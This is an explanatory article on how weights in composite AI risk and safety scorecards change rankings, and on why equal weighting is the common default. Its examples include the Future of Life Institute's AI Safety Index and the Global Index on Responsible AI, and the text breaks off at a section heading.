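# Weighting composite scores in AI risk assessment: how weights change rankings and why equal weighting is the default

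## What a composite score is and how AI risk scorecards use one

A composite score, or composite index, is one number that combines several separately measured indicators. International organisations have long published composite scores to compare countries on qualities that no single measurement captures, such as competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual on the subject, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 composite scores. They are now also used to rate AI companies and AI systems on safety and risk. The builder of a composite score must decide how much each indicator counts, and that decision can change the ranking.

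The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, gives each of nine AI companies one overall grade, based on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and press reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine returned. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The staff then arranged the evidence in a grading sheet for each domain, where they explained what each indicator covers and why it is included, and set out the facts for each company.

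Seven outside experts in AI research and governance read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade per domain, using absolute standards rather than comparing the companies with one another. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. A score must reach a letter's number to earn that letter, so the results table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C because a C+ requires 2.3, although the accompanying text gives it as a C+.

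The institute averages the grades within each domain before averaging across the six domains, so each domain counts equally however many reviewers grade it. Suppose seven reviewers grade one domain and three grade another. Each grade from the group of three makes up a third of a sixth of the overall score, or about 5.6 per cent, while each grade from the group of seven makes up about 2.4 per cent. If the institute had instead averaged all the grades together, the domain with seven reviewers would have counted more than twice as much as the domain with three.

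The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. The Governance and Accountability domain has four indicators, three on whistleblowing and one on the company's legal structure and mandate. One reviewer can let legal structure decide the grade, while another with the same evidence relies mainly on the whistleblowing record. The Future of Life Institute wanted its experts to use this discretion, but it acknowledges an "inherent tension" between that freedom and consistency across panelists and domains. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out how reviewers weighted the indicators. The weights on the six domains are public, however, and anyone can change them and recompute the ranking.

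A single grade per company is easy to report and remember, but it can combine very different results. Anthropic's C+, for example, includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain on preparing for extreme risks from future systems. The OECD lists ease of interpretation as one advantage of composite scores and warns that they can disguise serious failings in some dimensions. It also describes a long-running dispute between people who think a single score captures something real and attracts policymakers' attention, and people who would publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

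### Indicators, normalisation and the weighted average

An indicator is the lowest-level scored item, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. A domain is a group of indicators with its own sub-score; other publishers call this a pillar or dimension. A weight is the number that sets how much an indicator or domain counts when the builder combines it with others.

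Before combining indicators, the builder of a composite score has to put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. The AI Safety Index includes benchmark results, yes-or-no facts such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and descriptions of company culture. These can't be added together directly, so its reviewers use their judgement to turn the mixed evidence into a letter grade.

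Indexes that rest on statistics use a formula instead. The most familiar ones in the OECD's list are these:

- Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range, so that the worst subject gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which leaves extreme values with a larger effect on the total.
- A categorical scale assigns points to bands, for instance 100 for "fully achieved" and 50 for "partly achieved".

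If every company scores between 91 and 95 on a benchmark, min-max normalisation stretches those four points over the whole scale from 0 to 1, so a trivial gap becomes as wide as a serious gap on another benchmark.

With the indicators on one scale, the usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

S = Σ w_k x_k, with Σ w_k = 1

Here x_k is a subject's normalised score on component k, w_k is the weight of that component, and S is the composite score. Equal weighting means that all the weights are the same.

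A small invented example shows what the weights can do. Two companies have scores from 0 to 100 on three components.

| | Risk assessment | Governance | Transparency | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Company B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 63.3 | 60.0 |

With equal weights, company A gets (80 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 60 and company B gets (50 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 63.3, so B leads. If risk assessment gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, A gets 40 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 65 and B gets 25 + 17.5 + 17.5 = 60. The order reverses although neither company has done anything differently. If risk assessment has weight w and the other two split the rest evenly, A's lead over B is 30w − 20(1 − w), or 50w − 20, which is zero at w = 0.4. A therefore ranks first only when risk assessment gets more than 40 per cent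 of the weight, and it would be hard to prove that someone who chose 35 or 45 per cent was wrong.

Most published indexes average in stages, first within groups and then across them. Write W_d for the weight of domain d and w_dk for the weight of indicator k inside it. The score is then

S = Σ_d W_d (Σ_k w_dk x_dk)

and the indicator's share of the final score is the product W_d × w_dk. This product is the indicator's effective weight. With more levels, the product simply takes in every weight on the way up. COINr's *Weights*, part of the documentation for a software package that builds composite indexes, has an example in which every component carries the same nominal weight of 1. Some indicators nevertheless end up with 2 per cent of the index and others with 3.3 per cent. The size of the groups makes the difference: as *Weighting*, a chapter of the guide to the same package, explains,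 two equally weighted indicators in a group get 0.5 each and ten get 0.1 each.

The domains of the AI Safety Index also differ in how many indicators they contain. The index's 37 indicators have no effective weights because reviewers can weigh them as they like, but we can calculate the weights they would have if a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of the domain | Effective weight of each indicator, if split evenly |
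|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 16.7% | 1.7% |

By this calculation, a company's strategy for existential safety would count two and a half times as much as whether it signed the European code. A flat average over all 37 indicators would weight the two items equally, but it would cut the Existential Safety domain from 16.7 to 10.8 per cent of the total and raise Information Sharing to 27 per cent. The grouping also determines how new indicators change the weights. The 2026 edition added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. If a reviewer weights the indicators within a domain equally, each of the other seven in Current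 Harms falls from a seventh of the domain to a ninth, while the weights in the five other domains stay the same.

### Companies, countries and single systems

Company scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index, compare a handful of companies using mostly qualitative evidence that the companies themselves largely control. The scores depend mostly on expert judgement. Scorecards give readers a ranking of the companies and a grade for each, and the weights affect both.

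Country indexes are the older use of composite scores, and the OECD wrote its manual for them. Examples include the Human Development Index, the Corruption Perceptions Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. They typically cover many more subjects and draw on statistics in many different units, so normalisation needs an explicit formula. The builder often has to divide by population or national income to make large and small countries comparable.

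Other scores place a single AI system in a risk tier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The maximum points act as weights. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 of the 169 risk points, or 33 per cent, and questions about the impact of the decision up to 52, or 31 per cent. The single question on the type of decision is worth up to 8 points, or nearly 5 per cent, whereas a question in the impact section is worth up to 2.6 on average. The tool converts the department's total, which a high mitigation score can reduce, into a percentage and uses it to assign the system to one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. A higher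 score is worse, whereas in the AI Safety Index a higher score is better.

Weights affect tiers differently from rankings, because a system's tier depends on how its score compares with fixed thresholds rather than with other systems' scores. If a revision of the questionnaire added five percentage points to every system's score, the ranking would not change. But a system at 48 per cent would rise to 53 and move from Level II to Level III, and under the Canadian directive the level determines which safeguards the department must put in place.

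### What a weight expresses

People usually set weights by importance, giving a larger weight to a component that matters more. In a weighted average, however, the ratio of two weights also determines how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, as *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) sets out formally. If component j falls by one point, the total falls by w_j, and component r must rise by w_j / w_r points to restore it. In the example of companies A and B, risk assessment has a weight of 0.5 and governance has a weight of 0.25, so two points of governance make up for one lost point of risk assessment, whatever the starting level. A company could drop from 80 to 40 on risk assessment and recover the whole loss by rising from 20 to 100 on governance. Someone who said that risk assessment was "twice as important" may not have intended to allow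 that trade-off.

The difference between the two meanings is clearest when the units change. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income. If the builder switches to income per head, the rate has to become about 100 euros per person, and the weights have to change too, even though species and income are each as important as before. Normalisation does not remove the problem. The country with the largest economy has an income of 100,000 million euros, so 100 million is one thousandth of the top score. The highest income per head is 32,000 euros, so 100 euros is about three thousandths of the top score. The same preference therefore needs a different ratio of weights depending on how the builder measures income. Munda and Nardo argue that importance belongs to the thing measured, while a rate of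 exchange depends on the scale and the range of scores.

In training material from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which helped write the OECD's manual, Kovacic's *Weighting methods* gives both relative importance and trade-off as meanings of a weight. For scores based on averages, JRC's *Aggregation rules* (2019) says builders should read weights as trade-offs, not as importance coefficients. That is the safer reading for anyone auditing a weighted average, because the weights determine how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. In the AI Safety Index, equal domain weights mean that a one-point gain in Existential Safety, say from D to C, exactly offsets a one-point loss in Information Sharing, say from B to C. A reader who finds that exchange unacceptable disagrees with the weights, even if "all six domains are equally important" sounded reasonable.

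Some builders also use weights to reflect how far they trust the data. The OECD mentions the practice of giving more weight to statistically reliable indicators with broad coverage, and notes that this favours whatever is easy to measure. In AI safety, this conflicts with weighting by importance. Benchmark results are among the most comparable evidence in the AI Safety Index, so a builder who weights by reliability will give them more weight, though their importance may well justify less. One reviewer called the Current Harms domain, which leans on benchmarks, "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute itself treats benchmark performance as a floor. Spending on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is hardly ever public, so the index leaves it out, which gives it a weight of zero however much it matters.

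## Why equal weighting is the default, and how far the reasons hold

Most builders of composite scores avoid the argument over weights by giving every component the same one. *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, a review by Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018), calls this the most common scheme and lists five reasons for it. Equal weights are simple and look objective. Builders may also have no theory that would support different weights, or too little data to estimate them, and the people in charge may be unable to agree on anything else. The review adds that builders often fail to justify the choice adequately.

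### How common it is among AI indexes

Builders of AI indexes often do the same. The *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on AI governance and takes plain averages at every stage. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, tests whether a system stays within its authority, recovers safely from failures and leaves a usable record of its actions. Its overall score also starts from equal weights.

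Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine projects that measure AI across countries, seven of which produce an overall score. Three of the seven use equal weights: the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's AI and Democratic Values Index. The other four use unequal weights, so equal weighting is a common starting point but not a rule.

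| Index | Components that get equal weight | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | The six domains; reviewers weigh the indicators inside them freely | None for the domains |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Indicators within each dimension, dimensions within each pillar, and the four pillars | None in the scoring method |
| AI Preparedness Index, 2023 | Four dimensions | None in Puerta Pereira's summary |
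| Government AI Readiness Index, 2024 | Indicators within each dimension, dimensions within each pillar, and the three pillars | None in Puerta Pereira's summary |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2025 | 12 metrics | None in Puerta Pereira's summary |
| EmbodiedGovBench, 2026 | Four families of scores, and the metrics within each family | A "neutral default" |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023 to compare how open AI developers are, weights individual indicators equally. Its first edition gave one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. The OECD.AI Index has five components, one for each recommendation to policymakers in the OECD's AI principles. The OECD leaves the details of the method to a technical report and says it does not intend the index as a country ranking.

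Puerta Pereira's survey includes four indexes with unequal weights. One is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition assigned a specific weight to each pillar. Another is Stanford's country ranking. A panel of experts set its weights, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024).

### No grounds to prefer one component

A builder who has no grounds for ranking one component above another can appeal to the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that nothing distinguishes. For weights, the argument has an exact form. Suppose the builder treats every set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 as equally plausible. With K components, the average weight on each is 1/K. Because the score is linear in the weights, the average of all the possible scores is then the equally weighted score:

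E[Σ w_k x_k] = Σ E[w_k] x_k = (1/K) Σ x_k

Equal weighting gives the centre of the possible results, but other weights can still change who comes first. In the invented example of companies A and B, company B leads by 3.3 points with equal weights, while A leads whenever risk assessment gets more than 40 per cent of the weight, which is true of (1 − 0.4)², or 36 per cent, of all possible sets of weights. A builder with no opinion about the weights should therefore report B's lead as weak.

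Most builders also know more than the argument assumes. Suppose everyone involved agrees only that risk assessment is the most important of the three components, without saying by how much. Averaging over the sets of weights that fit this opinion gives 0.61 for risk assessment and 0.19 for each of the other two. Company A then scores 68.3 and company B 57.8, the reverse of their order under equal weights.

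Defenders of equal weights can reply that opinions about importance are unstable. Greco and colleagues cite a study in which 20 experts used two different methods to weight the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, a ranking of countries. In most cases, an expert's answers changed with the method. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in weight, such as 0.23 versus 0.19, but a weaker reason to discard an ordering of the indicators by importance that the experts would all accept.

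### Neutrality

Qin and colleagues defend their equal weights as a "neutral default that does not privilege any dimension a priori". Their benchmark has seven governance dimensions, but they apply the equal weights to four families of scores. The authority family covers one dimension and the other three cover two each, and the number of metrics also varies by family. Multiplying the default weights through gives each dimension's actual share of the total.

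| Dimension | Metrics in the overall score | Share by default | Share if the seven dimensions were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of capabilities | 3 | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| Safety of version upgrades | 4 | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Recovery from failure | 3 | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Completeness of the audit record | 4 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Human override | 2 | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Behaviour when conditions degrade | 1 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
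| Policies that still hold in a new setting | 1 | 5.0% | 14.3% |

Under the default of equal weights, unauthorised use counts five times as much as whether policies still hold when a robot moves from simulation to a public place. This may be justified, since a robot opening a door without permission is serious, and Qin and colleagues call unauthorised use a foundational dimension. But they never argue for the five-to-one ratio, which results from how they sorted 18 metrics into four families.

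In their worked example, a kitchen robot fetches a mug but opens a cabinet without the approval it needs, so it scores only 0.58 out of 1 for authority. This shortfall lowers its overall score by about 0.10 when families are weighted equally, but would lower it by 0.06 if dimensions were weighted equally.

Qin and colleagues, however, rely little on the argument that equal weights are neutral. They concede that nobody has calibrated the weights, and they publish a score for each dimension so readers can do without the total. They also recommend that anyone who applies the benchmark recompute the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flag every reversal. Equal weights used this way are provisional, so they need much less justification than final weights would.

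### Simplicity and acceptance

Equal weights avoid a negotiation over how much each component should count. They are no easier to compute than unequal weights, which for the AI Safety Index would require only a table of six percentages. But when weights are unequal, people can ask why one component gets 25 per cent and another 10. Greco and colleagues warn that debates among stakeholders can become endless when an index has many indicators or an ill-defined aim. Agreement is even harder in international comparisons, because countries have different priorities.

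The Human Development Index is the usual example of what a simple score can achieve. Critics have called its method arbitrary since it first appeared, yet it is the best-known composite score in the world. The economist Amartya Sen, once a leading critic of combining indicators into one number, changed his mind after seeing the attention and debate the index attracted. His change of mind supports publishing a single number, but it is weak support for equal weights, since an index with published unequal weights might have attracted the same attention.

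Greco and colleagues argue that choosing equal weights for convenience, when a properly grounded alternative exists, is a large oversimplification. They also argue that open debate between experts and the public could settle many of the disagreements that equal weights are supposed to avoid.

Equal weighting is also less simple than it appears when an index has several levels. Puerta Pereira reports that all indicators, dimensions and pillars in the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index have equal weight, but this is true only within each group. The Government pillar, one of three, has four dimensions. The Vision dimension has a single indicator, whether the country has a national AI strategy, so that indicator's effective weight is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 per cent. Data protection and privacy legislation shares the Governance and Ethics dimension with four other indicators, so its effective weight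 is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1.7 per cent. A country therefore gets five times as much credit for publishing a strategy as for legislating on data protection.

### Protection against weights chosen to favour a result

A builder who can choose weights after seeing the data has a lot of power over the results. Any weighted average lies between a subject's lowest and highest component scores, so by choosing domain weights the Future of Life Institute could have given Anthropic anything from a D+ to a B+. It could also have changed the ranking. Meta comes fourth overall but got a D- on Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, so putting enough weight on that domain would move both Chinese companies above Meta. Greco and colleagues cite two analyses of science and technology indicators in which different weights changed the country rankings so much that their authors spoke of manipulation.

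Equal weights remove this freedom at one level, but the builder still decides which indicators to include, how to normalise them and how to group them. If the institute divided Information Sharing, Anthropic's best domain, into two domains and kept all domains equal, its share of the total would rise from one sixth to two sevenths. A builder who wanted to favour one company could make such a split and still truthfully say that all domains have equal weight.

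The builder of an index protects readers by committing to its structure before seeing the results. The Future of Life Institute partly does this by keeping 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it hard to tailor the index to one year's scores. A publisher that fixed unequal weights in advance and kept them from year to year would offer much the same protection. Equal weights do have one practical advantage, which is that an outside auditor can easily see when a publisher abandons them.

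### The indivisibility of rights

One argument for equal weights is specific to human rights indexes. If all rights are equal and depend on one another, the people building an index should not rank them, so equal weights seem to follow. KidsRights, which ranks countries on how they implement the Convention on the Rights of the Child, gives each domain equal weight and averages the indicators within it. The argument matters for AI because the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries on five dimensions linked to human rights, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

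The same premise can lead to a very different formula. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) scores about 190 countries on civil freedoms, safety from the state, and economic and social rights. In HRMI's *Rights Intelligence Dataset* (2024), a country's overall score cannot exceed its score on its weakest dimension. HRMI justifies this rule by the principle in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that all rights are equal and interdependent. A country that scores 5 out of 5 on two dimensions and 1 on the third would get 3.7 from an equally weighted average, but no more than 1 under HRMI's rule.

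HRMI's reading seems closer to what indivisibility means. Any weighted average lets good schools make up for torture at a fixed rate, and equal weights only make that rate one to one. Someone who believes no right may be traded for another should object to averaging before worrying about the weights.

One reasonable defense of equal weights is that an index has to combine its parts somehow, and equal weights at least avoid declaring one right more valuable than another. This defense applies only to components that are rights. The three focus areas in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI were human rights, responsible AI governance and responsible AI capacities, and no declaration puts a government's capacities on a par with its citizens' rights. The defense does not apply to the AI Safety Index at all, because its six domains are company practices and outcomes.

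### Statistical robustness

A more technical defence comes from psychologists in the 1970s who studied how best to combine several pieces of information, such as test scores, to forecast an outcome, such as a student's later grades. The standard tool was regression, which finds the weights that best fit a sample of past cases. The alternative was unit weighting, which puts every predictor on a standard scale, reverses any whose higher values point towards a lower outcome, and adds them up.

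Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) collects results from several such comparisons. The figures are correlations between forecast and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

| Task | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
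| Grades of 90 graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights predicted better than the human judges in every task, and better than regression in both student samples. Regression was clearly better only with the psychiatric patients, the largest of these samples. Even random weights with the correct signs did as well as the average judge or better. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking the relevant variables but bad at combining them.

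Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1975), in *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making*, had explained mathematically why this happens. Regression estimates its weights from a sample, and when there are few cases and many predictors, the estimates partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Unit weights aren't estimated, so they have no sampling error, and they can't reverse the true order of importance between two predictors. Einhorn and Hogarth also derived the lowest possible correlation between a regression score and a unit-weighted score. This minimum rises as the predictors become more correlated and falls as their number grows, and they found it to be fairly high in most applied settings.

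Howard Wainer (1976), in a paper subtitled *It Don't Make No Nevermind*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of the true ones. He took k uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. Each true weight has a variance of 0.5²/12, or 1/48, and the expected loss in explained variance is k times that, or k/48. Wainer gave the loss as k/96, which John Laughlin corrected in 1978. With three predictors, the true weights would explain about 81 per cent of the variance in the outcome on average, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less.

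Wainer's range matters a great deal because it excludes any predictor that is nearly irrelevant and any that dominates the rest. If the true weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a score that uses them explains 83 per cent of the variance, while the best equally weighted score explains only 40 per cent. People who think extreme risks from AI outweigh all its other harms believe the true weights look like this.

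#### Scorecards without an outcome

All these results measure accuracy against an outcome that was later observed, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a faculty rating. The AI Safety Index has no such outcome, so nobody can look up how safe Anthropic or Mistral really was in 2026 and check which weights came closest. Without one, the statement that equal weights "lose little" accuracy has no definite meaning.

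Equal weights beat regression because regression weights contained sampling error, and that reason is also missing here. A builder who gives Existential Safety a third of the total is expressing a priority and hasn't estimated anything from a sample. A bigger data set would not correct a wrong priority. The closest parallel to sampling error is the inconsistency of experts, which adds noise to their weights, and to that extent the old argument still applies.

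The psychologists also worked with predictors whose direction was clear, such as test scores, which tend to rise with grades. In AI governance, people can disagree about whether an indicator should raise or lower a score. Zeng and colleagues had to decide that exposure to AI risk counts against a country, and they subtract that dimension from 100 before averaging. People may also disagree about whether a company's military contracts are a harm or a public service, and results about the size of weights can't settle which sign the indicator should have.

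Dawes recommended equal weights even for some goals that nobody had measured, such as how fulfilled graduates would become in their professions. That advice rests on an analogy with the measured cases and assumes that a real quality exists, that each variable is a symptom of it, and that a higher score on each variable indicates more of it. An index fits these assumptions poorly if its components define what "responsible" means rather than merely reflect it.

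#### Wilks's result

An older result does not require outcome data. In 1938, the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that two sums of the same variables with different positive weights become more alike as the number of variables grows, provided that the variables are positively correlated and the weight is not concentrated in a few of them. If an index has many variables and meets these conditions, the choice of weights hardly matters, regardless of which variables are truly more important.

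The simplest case shows how it works. Let all components be standardised and let every pair have the same correlation r. For weights w that add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted score and the equally weighted score of K components is

√[ (r + (1 − r)/K) / (r + (1 − r) Σ w_k²) ]

If three components have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, then Σ w_k² = 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.46. The formula gives √(0.333/0.46), or about 0.85, if the components are uncorrelated, and √(0.667/0.73), or about 0.96, if they correlate at 0.5. Giving one component six times the weight of another therefore changes the scores little when the components are correlated.

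How much weighting changes a composite score depends more on the correlation between the components than on their number. Suppose half the components get three times the weight of the other half. If the components correlate at 0.5, the weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.98 with four components and 0.997 with forty. If the components are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at 0.89 with either four or forty.

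Under the formula, a weighted score correlates least with the equally weighted score when one component takes all the weight, so that Σ w_k² equals 1. Even then, the correlation is 0.82 for three components that correlate with each other at 0.5.

The AI Safety Index does well on this test. Its published domain grades, converted to grade points, correlate with each other at about 0.85 on average across the nine companies. If every pair of domains correlated at exactly 0.85, even a ranking by one domain alone would correlate at 0.94 with the equally weighted score. The top three companies lead in almost every domain, so they would rank highest under nearly any weights. Current Harms fits this pattern least well, which is why changing its weight could lower Meta's rank.

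Equal weighting is harder to defend for country indexes. Zeng and colleagues report that high-income countries score much better than poorer ones on AI development and on governance instruments, such as laws and strategies. Poorer countries score slightly better on the governance environment, where they are less exposed to AI risk, and on effectiveness, where public acceptance of AI is higher. When components favor different countries like this, Wilks's condition fails and the weights can matter a lot.

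A high correlation can also hide changes that readers care about. If scores follow a normal distribution and two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.96, roughly one in ten pairs of subjects will be in the opposite order in the second set. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so three or four pairs would switch order. A psychologist forecasting the grades of hundreds of students can ignore such changes, but a company that drops from fourth to fifth in a published ranking probably won't.

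Overlap between components makes an index robust, but it also gives components that correlate strongly with the rest influence beyond their stated weights.

### Equal at which level

An index with groups can be weighted equally in several ways, though the arguments so far assume only one. In the AI Safety Index, giving equal weight to indicators instead of domains would cut Existential Safety from 16.7 to 10.8 per cent of the total. A third option is to give equal weight to subgroups within a domain, since the institute's list sorts the indicators of some domains this way. Governance and Accountability, for example, has one subgroup for company structure and another for three whistleblowing indicators. The next table shows how much five indicators would count under each version of equal weighting, if reviewers split their attention evenly.

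| Indicator | All 37 indicators equal | Domains equal, then indicators | Domains equal, then subgroups, then indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company structure and mandate | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Existential safety strategy | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Policy engagement on AI regulation | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Transparency of whistleblowing policy | 2.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Signing the EU code of practice | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

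A company's legal structure counts as much as whether it signed the European code in the first version, and ten times as much in the third. Each version could reasonably be called "equal weighting". This ambiguity is also the most serious problem for the principle of insufficient reason. A builder with no reason to prefer any domain or any indicator can't weight both domains and indicators equally unless every domain has the same number of indicators.

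Giving domains equal weight can produce a different ranking from giving indicators equal weight. If two companies have the same grades in four domains, but the first is a full grade ahead on Existential Safety and half a grade behind on Information Sharing, the first ranks higher when domains have equal weight. It ranks lower when indicators have equal weight, because Existential Safety has 4 indicators and Information Sharing has 10, so its lead counts for 4 × 1 = 4 and its deficit for 10 × 0.5 = 5.

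The actual grades in the Summer 2026 edition happen to be less sensitive. Weighting the published letters by the number of indicators in each domain changes the order of only one pair of companies. Alibaba Cloud gets 0.84 and Z.ai 0.76, whereas Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores. Rounding to letters causes that reversal, since Alibaba Cloud also leads when the letters are weighted equally. The weights do change some gaps. Calculated from the same letters, xAI's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 0.22 to 0.13 grade points, mainly because DeepSeek does better than xAI on Current Harms, which would count for 24 per cent of the total instead of 17.

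Weighting all indicators equally has a weakness: it favors topics that are easy to split into many items. Information Sharing has ten indicators partly because signatures and published documents are easy to list. Two of the ten record whether a company returned the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence. In a flat average, those two together would count half as much as all of Existential Safety.

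Equal weights across domains are easier to defend when the domains come from an outside source rather than the index builder's own categories. The five components of the OECD.AI Index mirror five recommendations that governments have adopted, so a builder who weighted them equally could at least point to a text that lists them side by side. The Future of Life Institute can point to outside models for part of its structure, since it says its domains echo principles in the EU code of practice and in the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary scheme under which AI developers report on their practices. However, it notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address one of its domains, existential safety.

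### Equal weights as a value judgement

Greco and colleagues report that several critics reject the claim that equal weights are objective. These critics argue that equal weights are as subjective as any other arbitrary set and blur the difference between essential and minor indicators. Chowdhury and Squire, two economists quoted in the review, called equal weights convenient but "universally considered to be wrong".

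The AGILE Index is a plain average of four pillars, one of which measures a country's level of AI development (research, infrastructure and industry). High-income countries average 48 on this pillar, while upper-middle and lower-middle-income countries together average 24. High-income countries lead by 55 to 45 overall, but would lead by about 57 to 52 without the development pillar. Giving AI development a quarter of the governance score therefore nearly doubles the gap. Zeng and colleagues hold that governance should keep pace with development, which may justify measuring both. But this doesn't explain why a country should get a better governance score for having a bigger AI industry, or why development should count for a quarter of the score.

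Unequal weights are also a value judgement, so this objection can't show that another set is better. It does show that equal weights need as much defending as any other set. A builder can defend them openly, for instance as a compromise between groups who disagree about which risks matter most, and readers can then judge whether the compromise is fair.

In the AI Safety Index, that compromise would have to be acceptable to people with very different views of the danger. The institute gave existential safety its own domain because it considers planning for such risks "a pressing need", but the domain counts for one sixth of the grade only because the index has six equally weighted domains. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten human survival may think that is far too little, while someone who thinks such fears distract from present harms may think it is too much.

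## Finding the influence each indicator really has

The stated weights of an index give each component's share within its own group. An indicator's real effect on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary and how strongly they correlate with other indicators' scores. An auditor can find this effect by first multiplying the weights, then checking the scales and measuring the correlations.

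### Multiplying the weights

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives every weight used in the index's second edition, which makes it a good case to practise on. The index has 38 indicators. One of them, government use of AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, only reduces a country's score at the end. The other 37 are arranged in a grid of five dimensions and three pillars.

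Each dimension gets 20 per cent of the total weight. Within every dimension, AI policy gets 60 per cent, civil society engagement 10 per cent and enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, 30 per cent. The team adapted these shares from a points-allocation exercise it held for the first edition. Indicators in the same cell of the grid split the cell's weight equally, but some cells contain more indicators than others, so a policy indicator in a group of three has an effective weight of 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.6 / 3) and one in a group of four has 3 per cent.

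| Dimension | AI policy | Civil society engagement | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and Diversity | 3 indicators at 4% | 1 at 2% | 3 at 2% |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 4 at 3% | 1 at 2% | 2 at 3% |
| Labour and Skills | 3 at 4% | 1 at 2% | 2 at 3% |
| Trust and Safety | 4 at 3% | 1 at 2% | 5 at 1.2% |
| AI Use in Public Service | 3 at 4% | 1 at 2% | 3 at 2% |

The products add up to 100 per cent, which is a quick check on the group sizes. Adeleke and colleagues write that "all indicators carry equal weight", but this is true only within a cell. Across the index, the largest effective weight is more than three times the smallest. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources counts for 3 per cent, as much as its policies on human oversight of AI. Data protection and privacy counts for only 1.2 per cent, because its cell has more indicators.

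An auditor can extend the multiplication to the points that make up each indicator. Each policy indicator has a maximum of 22 points: 16 for policy documents and 6 for government initiatives. Up to 12 of the 16 depend on the type of document. A guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. The type of document therefore accounts for up to 12/22 of the AI policy pillar, or 33 per cent of the index. Provisions for implementing a policy, such as a responsible body, a budget or monitoring, are worth 1 point of the 22, or 2.7 per cent of the index. Initiatives, which are the main evidence that a government has acted, account for 16 per cent.

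### How scaling changes the weights

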